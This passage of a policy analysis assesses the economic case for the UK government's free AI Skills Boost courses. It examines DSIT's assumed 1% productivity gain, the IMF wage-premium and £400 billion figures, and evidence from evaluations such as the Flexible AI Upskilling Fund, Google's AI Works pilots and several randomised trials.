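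A 1% gain is worth £770 a year per worker, or about what they produce in 22 minutes of each 37-hour week. Someone who learns to write routine letters with AI could save that much time. But DSIT wrote that it was "cautiously" assuming the 1%, which it did not derive from a study of these or similar courses. It called the resulting estimate "highly uncertain". The estimated total rises or falls in proportion to the assumed gain.

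The number of people matters just as much, since 10 million completed courses could come from 5 million people who take two each.

| Gain in output per worker | 10 million people | 5 million people taking two courses each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £7.7 billion a year | £3.85 billion a year |
| 0.1% | £770 million a year | £385 million a year |

The figures for 5 million people assume that a second course adds nothing. If it added as much as the first, the total would equal the one in the first column, but a second introduction to chatbots would probably add less.

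Even the lowest figure in the table would be a good return on the public money spent on the AI Skills Hub. But DSIT left out a bigger cost, the time workers spend learning. If workers average 1,600 hours a year, an hour of work produces about £48. A 20-minute course taken in working time then costs about £16 in lost output, and a nine-hour course about £430. With a 1% gain, the longer course pays for itself in about seven months. With a 0.1% gain, it takes more than five years, by which time the lessons may be out of date.

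DSIT also in effect assumed that none of the 10 million would have made the same gain without the programme. If half would have, the programme's benefit is half the estimate, even if every worker's output rises by 1%.

Executives' reports provide a rough check on the 1%. Nine in ten told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to their firms' productivity over the past three years, but on average they expected it to add 1.4% over the next three. A 1% gain for 10 million workers would add about 0.3% to UK output, roughly a fifth of what the executives expected from AI altogether. Training could plausibly account for that much if it persuades people to start using AI, but that is a large share for courses that can take under 20 minutes.

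The £7.5 billion should not be added to the £55 billion to £140 billion, because the gain from AI across the economy presumably already includes any gain from workers using AI better.

### The IMF's wage premium

The UK government cited research from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to make a 1% gain look cautious. The research associated AI skills in the UK with wages about 7.5% to 8% higher within the same occupation. DSIT was right not to use 7.5% in its calculation, which would have made the programme appear to be worth about £58 billion a year.

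The premium is a correlation. Comparing people within an occupation removes the most obvious problem, that software engineers both know more about AI and earn more than cleaners. But a marketing manager with AI skills may also have more experience or work for a richer company in London, and might earn more than other marketing managers even without those skills. The cause can also run the other way, since a well-paid job at a large firm often comes with AI tools and time to learn them.

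The skills may also be different. An employer who pays extra for AI skills may want someone who can build a forecasting system or redesign how a department works. That employer wouldn't necessarily pay extra for a badge that people can earn in a lunch break without a test.

Part of any wage premium for AI skills exists because few people have them, so the premium should shrink if 10 million workers acquire them. Those workers' output could still rise, but the extra pay some workers get today is a poor guide to how much it would rise.

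DSIT also cited a review of research to support its statement that using AI is associated with substantial productivity gains. The training produces such gains only if it leads people to use AI more or better than they otherwise would.

### The £400 billion quoted by companies

Google and LinkedIn used an even larger figure in the January announcement. Maureen Costello of Google Cloud said that AI training was key to unlocking "over £400 billion in growth by 2030", and Sue Duke of LinkedIn spoke of more than £400 billion in extra productive capacity.

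The UK government attributes the £400 billion figure to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. It says AI adoption could boost the economy by "up to" that amount by 2030, through innovation and higher productivity at work, whereas the companies treated the figure as a minimum.

Like the £140 billion, the £400 billion is an estimate for AI adoption in general. In October 2025 the government confusingly presented the whole sum as a skills gap, in a press release headed "Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap". A lack of skills may stop the country from gaining some of that money, but the price of software, poor management and the many businesses that see no use for AI are also obstacles, so training alone would not bring in the full £400 billion even if everyone took it.

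Neither the companies nor the government said whether the £400 billion was for one year or a total over several. If it was for 2030 alone, it would be nearly three times DSIT's most optimistic case, and AI would have to raise the output of the whole economy by about 14%. A total over several years would be much more plausible. DSIT's medium case adds up to about £420 billion from 2025 to 2030, assuming steady economic growth, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

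## What evaluations of similar training have found

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of what AI Skills Boost learners gained from their courses. The closest evidence comes from an earlier government subsidy for AI training, Google's own pilots, a few small experiments and research for Skills England. None of these tested a free, short online course that British workers take alone and at their own pace, so each is only a partial guide.

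### The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund

On 28 January 2026, the day Kendall expanded AI Skills Boost, the government published DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), which Ipsos carried out. The fund, which opened in April 2024, paid half the cost of AI training, up to £10,000, for small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services, such as accountants and advertising agencies. Each firm had to find a course from a government-accredited provider, put its staff through it and then claim the money.

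DSIT had £7.4 million to spend and hoped to train about 4,300 employees at 2,000 firms. It expected 4,000 firms to apply, which would have let it fund half and compare them with the rest in a randomised trial. Only 553 applied, about one in a thousand of the small firms in the sector, even though DSIT extended the deadline by six weeks. It approved 327, and 181 of those (55%) claimed funding. DSIT paid out £381,096, about 5% of the budget.

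DSIT dropped the randomised trial because so few firms had applied that it could not have detected an effect. This was a serious loss, because the money came from a Treasury budget for testing which labour market policies work. A successful trial would have measured the effect of AI training, and the government could have used the result in its estimate for AI Skills Boost. Instead, it had to assume a 1% gain in output.

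### Why firms did not apply or claim

DSIT concluded that many eligible firms either had not heard of the fund or were not motivated to apply. Ipsos also interviewed ten firms that had registered an interest but gone no further. Some owners lacked the time to fill in the application or the money for their half of the cost. Others thought registering an interest was the application, and gave up when they found another stage. Some had found a course they liked but wrongly believed it was ineligible because its provider was not accredited. The smallest firms often did not know what training they needed, and searching for it took them a long time.

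Delays probably explain many of the missing claims. DSIT had planned to send grant agreements in June 2024 but did not send some until early October, and firms had to finish the training by the end of March 2025. By then some courses were no longer available. Other firms had needed the training for a particular project and either paid for it themselves or finished the project without it. DSIT does not know how many of the 146 firms that never made a claim still trained their staff.

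AI Skills Boost avoids most of these problems. It is free and has no application form, and Skills England has already chosen a short list of courses, which is what Ipsos suggested future schemes offer. The new programme should find it much easier to attract small firms, though their staff will still need to find the time. The fund also shows the risk in setting targets. DSIT had assumed that 1% of the sector's small firms would apply, and later said it should have tested its assumptions about demand more thoroughly.

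### Who the fund reached

The fund mostly reached firms that were already interested in AI. Of the successful firms that answered a survey, 84% had AI in their business plans and 44% had paid for or provided AI training in the previous year. Of the employees they chose for the training, 64% had received other AI training in the past 12 months. Some firms told Ipsos they would have bought the training without the subsidy. Free voluntary courses will probably attract similar people.

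Ipsos heard from only 73 firms, 22% of those it asked, and 105 employees. The firms that answered were also more committed than the rest, since 95% said they would claim the grant and only 55% of all successful firms did. About half had not yet done the training, so the answers mainly describe people's situation before it.

Even so, only 46% of the employees said they could check the quality of AI's output, although 84% said they understood its risks. Most had taken an AI course in the past year, usually on basic concepts. It seems quite possible to finish such a course knowing that chatbots make mistakes but still be unable to find them.

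Employees also cited lack of time more often than lack of skill as a reason for using AI less than several times a day. Of the 53 who answered that question, 28% had no time to research how to use it in their job, 26% did not know how they could use it and 21% said they lacked the skills. A course can help with the last two, but only an employer can give staff time to experiment.

Most firms (62%) expected the trained employees to become more efficient, but only 33% expected the whole firm's productivity to rise. In later interviews, most firms said they understood AI better, but some had not changed how they worked. One firm had given all its staff access to ChatGPT, and another had written a code of practice for AI. In a later phase, Ipsos will use official data on firms to look for effects on productivity. DSIT has funded the evaluation until 2027.

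### Google's AI Works pilots

The figures in Google's *AI Works* (2025) are much more encouraging. Google offered training to about 1,700 people in schools, a trade union and small businesses between September 2024 and early 2025, and hired the research company Public First to study the results. Most participants got between two and a half and five hours of live teaching:

- **Education:** staff at two groups of schools had a 2.5-hour workshop in person, followed by optional online sessions of 45 minutes each.
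- **Union members:** members of Community, whose trade union represents steelworkers and care workers among others, had three one-hour webinars and could book individual mentoring.
- **Small businesses:** people recruited through Enterprise Nation had five one-hour webinars and four half-hour lunchtime sessions, or a full day in person.

Public First surveyed people before the training and again three months after it. The share using AI every day at least doubled in all three groups. But in two of the groups, far fewer people answered the second survey, and those who had taken up AI were probably more willing to reply. The last column of this table shows how much this could affect the results, assuming that the missing people all belonged to the original group and that none of them used AI daily.

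| Group | Answered before | Answered three months after | Daily users before | Daily users after | Daily users after, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 506 | 104 | 19% | 47% | 10% |
| Union members | 145 | 122 | 9% | 29% | 24% |
| Small businesses | 594 | 95 | 29% | 60% | 10% |

The worst case is far too harsh, because some of the missing people were using AI daily before the training. But it shows that the union result is the most reliable of the three. Replies fell much less among union members than in the other two groups, and their daily use would have risen even if everyone who dropped out had avoided AI. The union members who replied were also the most promising group for a national programme, with an average age of 53 and little confidence in using AI at the start. However, Google offered the training to 404 union members, and only about a third answered each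 survey.

Public First had no comparison group of similar people who weren't trained. Its national polls show that the share of workers using AI at work rose from 28% to 34% between August 2024 and March 2025, so some of the trainees would have started using AI without the training. That rise is too small to explain why daily use tripled among union members, but those members had volunteered for an AI course and may well have been about to try AI anyway.

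Participants estimated that AI was saving them 122 hours a year. That is over 7% of a 1,600-hour working year, far above the 1% gain that DSIT assumed for AI Skills Boost. Some participants were already saving time with AI before the training, so the estimate does not measure the training's effect. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and they may not use all the time saved for other work.

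Google acknowledges that the pilots were "not a formal academic study". It also benefits when more people use Gemini, its AI model, which featured in the training. It used the results to ask the government to recognise short AI courses and guarantee AI training for public employees. The survey results are still reasonable evidence that a few hours of good teaching can get hesitant workers to use AI, but they are weak evidence of how many will do so or how much they will gain.

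They are weaker still as evidence for the foundation courses. Google found no significant difference between people it trained in person and people it trained online, which suggests that training can be expanded cheaply. But its online sessions were live, with job-specific demonstrations and a trainer to answer questions, and the union's members could also book half an hour with a mentor. Someone taking a recorded 20-minute course on the AI Skills Hub has no trainer, mentor or job-specific demonstrations.

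### Randomised trials of short training

A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of Google's pilots. Researchers choose at random who gets the training, so keen people are equally likely to end up in either group.

*Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports the best result for short courses. In the study, 164 law students took an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, another could use a chatbot, and a third could use a chatbot after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the chatbot from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than those who had access to the chatbot without training. If the training had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. Students who had access without training did no better than those without AI.

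The ten-minute lesson in this trial seems to be shorter than any of the foundation courses, which suggests that even a very short course can be useful. Chen and Bao think the training worked mainly by persuading more students to use AI rather than by making existing users better at it, though their estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. If they are right, a short course may most help people who have access to AI but hesitate to use it. But the participants were law students who did a set task straight after the lesson, with a chatbot available. A receptionist who takes a course at home may wait days for a chance to use what she learned, or find that her employer has blocked the chatbot.

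Two other experiments measured learning rather than work. A review of such trials, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), describes one with 95 undergraduates revising construction engineering. Some had only lecture slides, some also had an AI assistant, and some had the assistant and a framework for writing questions to it. On a later test without AI, the group with the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, enough to move an average student to about the 80th percentile. Those who used the assistant without guidance gained almost nothing. The study was small and included only students, but like the law exam, it suggests that people get much more from AI when someone shows them how to use it.

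In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a 2026 study of 313 American adults, some participants took an interactive lesson in which they played an AI model in training. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy about 7% higher than the comparison group did, with an average score of 55.2 against 51.4. People often feel more knowledgeable just after a lesson, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do a month later.

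Researchers at Harvard and the business school INSEAD also ran a much larger experiment, on 515 start-up companies. McAulay, in *Harvard INSEAD AI Training Experiment*, writes that both groups received the same AI tools and technical training during a three-month programme, but only one also studied examples of how other firms used AI. *Field Experiment on 515 Startups Shows AI Adoption Boosts Revenue 1.9x*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that the examples led to 44% more AI adoption and 1.9 times the revenue. Those figures need checking against the original paper, and start-up founders can reorganise their companies in a way most employees can't. But if the result is right, firms needed help seeing where AI would be worth using as well as training in how to use it.

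### Time, practice and support from employers

Skills England's research partner, Nisreen Ameen, reached a similar view by asking employers and trainers. *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026) recommends short training that fits around people's work, lets them practise on real tasks and can be revisited as the technology changes. It describes learning to use AI as a journey rather than "a one-off intervention". Employers told Ameen that the main limits on training were a lack of protected time, too few staff to cover for colleagues, and cost. They mentioned a lack of awareness less often.

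Ameen turned these findings into a checklist for good AI training. The foundation courses meet some of its criteria because they are short, flexible and self-paced. They need an employer's help to meet others, including paid or protected time to learn, practice in situations from the learner's own job, and training that fits the systems the learner uses at work. Ameen also recommends making training compulsory before staff use AI tools at work, especially with confidential information, whereas the foundation courses are voluntary.

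The research does not fully support the claim in its title. Ameen drew on 23 workshops with about 150 organisations, ten case studies and a survey with 536 responses. She chose nearly all the case studies from organisations that workshop participants had identified as promising, so the case studies cannot show how often the same approach fails elsewhere. The survey used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to complete small tasks, and 97% of the organisations surveyed already used AI. She acknowledges that the sample does not fully represent the UK economy. Her recommendations are sensible, but they are based on what people think works rather than on a comparison of trained and untrained staff.

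Slater, of Skills England, made the same case for employer support in *AI skills at work* in June 2026. She wrote that many people learn through trial and error, online videos or colleagues. She called this a useful starting point, but said it can lead to unsafe or ineffective use of AI without the right support. An online course could have the same problem if nobody at work follows it up.

The Learning and Work Institute, which researches adult education and employment, put more emphasis on money and management. Grant (2026) reports in *Building an AI-ready workforce* that 25% of large firms use AI extensively, compared with 11% of small ones, and that 26% of small organisations do not use it at all. The institute wants the government to give employers better information and stronger incentives to invest in skills. It also wants better leadership skills and more flexible technical qualifications.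 These proposals concern employers or the training system, whereas AI Skills Boost mainly offers courses to individuals.

### Where the findings clash

These sources disagree about the main barrier. Ameen says it is capacity, not awareness. Public First's polls for Google suggest it is relevance, since most workers thought AI had nothing to do with their job, and most were already confident they could use it. The difference probably comes from whom they asked. Nearly all of Ameen's organisations had already found a use for AI, which may explain why they worried about time. Public First polled workers in general, most of whom did not use AI at work.

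A short free course could help both groups a little. It takes less time than other training, and a good example might convince someone that AI is relevant to their work. But people who think AI is irrelevant have little reason to sign up. In Google's pilots, schools, a union and a small-business network offered them the training, and the NHS and the business groups could do the same for AI Skills Boost.

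Whether workers think they are allowed to use AI also matters. Teachers in Google's pilots worried that using it was cheating. After their training, only 46% of the union members felt confident that they understood their employer's AI policy, which a national course cannot teach them.

The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund gives some reason to doubt the institute's call for stronger incentives, because it offered firms an incentive and 95% of its money went unspent. This does not prove that incentives fail, since the fund covered only one sector, applicants waited months for a reply, and small firms had to find half the money themselves. But AI Skills Boost training is already free, so a discount on course fees would achieve little. Paying small employers for the hours their staff spend learning would address the shortage of time more directly, though it would cost far more and some firms would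 claim for training they had already planned.

### Trials still under way

Several larger randomised trials should give better answers, though none appears to have published results yet.

*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes an ongoing trial of a short, free online course for owners of very small businesses in Chile. The course uses examples from marketing, stock control and bookkeeping to teach owners how to write instructions for AI. The researchers will measure whether owners adopt AI and whether their businesses do better. Of all the trials, this is the closest in form to AI Skills Boost, but the course also teaches basic business skills, so it may be hard to tell which part caused any improvement.

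*AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) is a registered UK trial of ways to get small and medium-sized firms to use AI. It is due to end on 31 December 2026 and will use company records as well as surveys, so the results won't depend entirely on what owners report. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) will test whether training improves performance in a relationship-based job at a global bank. It runs until June 2027.

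The largest evaluation is at the Spanish bank BBVA. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) sets out a plan to randomly divide about 10,000 employees into four equal groups, which would get short AI training sessions, encouraging emails, both or neither. The training and emails were due to run for four weeks from 18 May 2026. The researchers, three of whom work for OpenAI, planned to count the messages that employees send to OpenAI's tools and check whether use lasts into the second month. Counting messages is more reliable than asking people how often they use AI, but it doesn't measure whether they work better. Someone who sends five messages to fix a bad answer also counts as a heavier user than someone who gets a good answer the first time.

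A large British employer could copy much of this design. An NHS trust, for example, could invite a randomly chosen half of its staff to take a foundation course this spring and the rest in the autumn. Before the autumn course, it could compare how often the two groups used AI and how well they spotted errors in a sample document. If it included everyone invited in the spring, even those who ignored the email, it would also measure the effect of inviting staff to a voluntary course.
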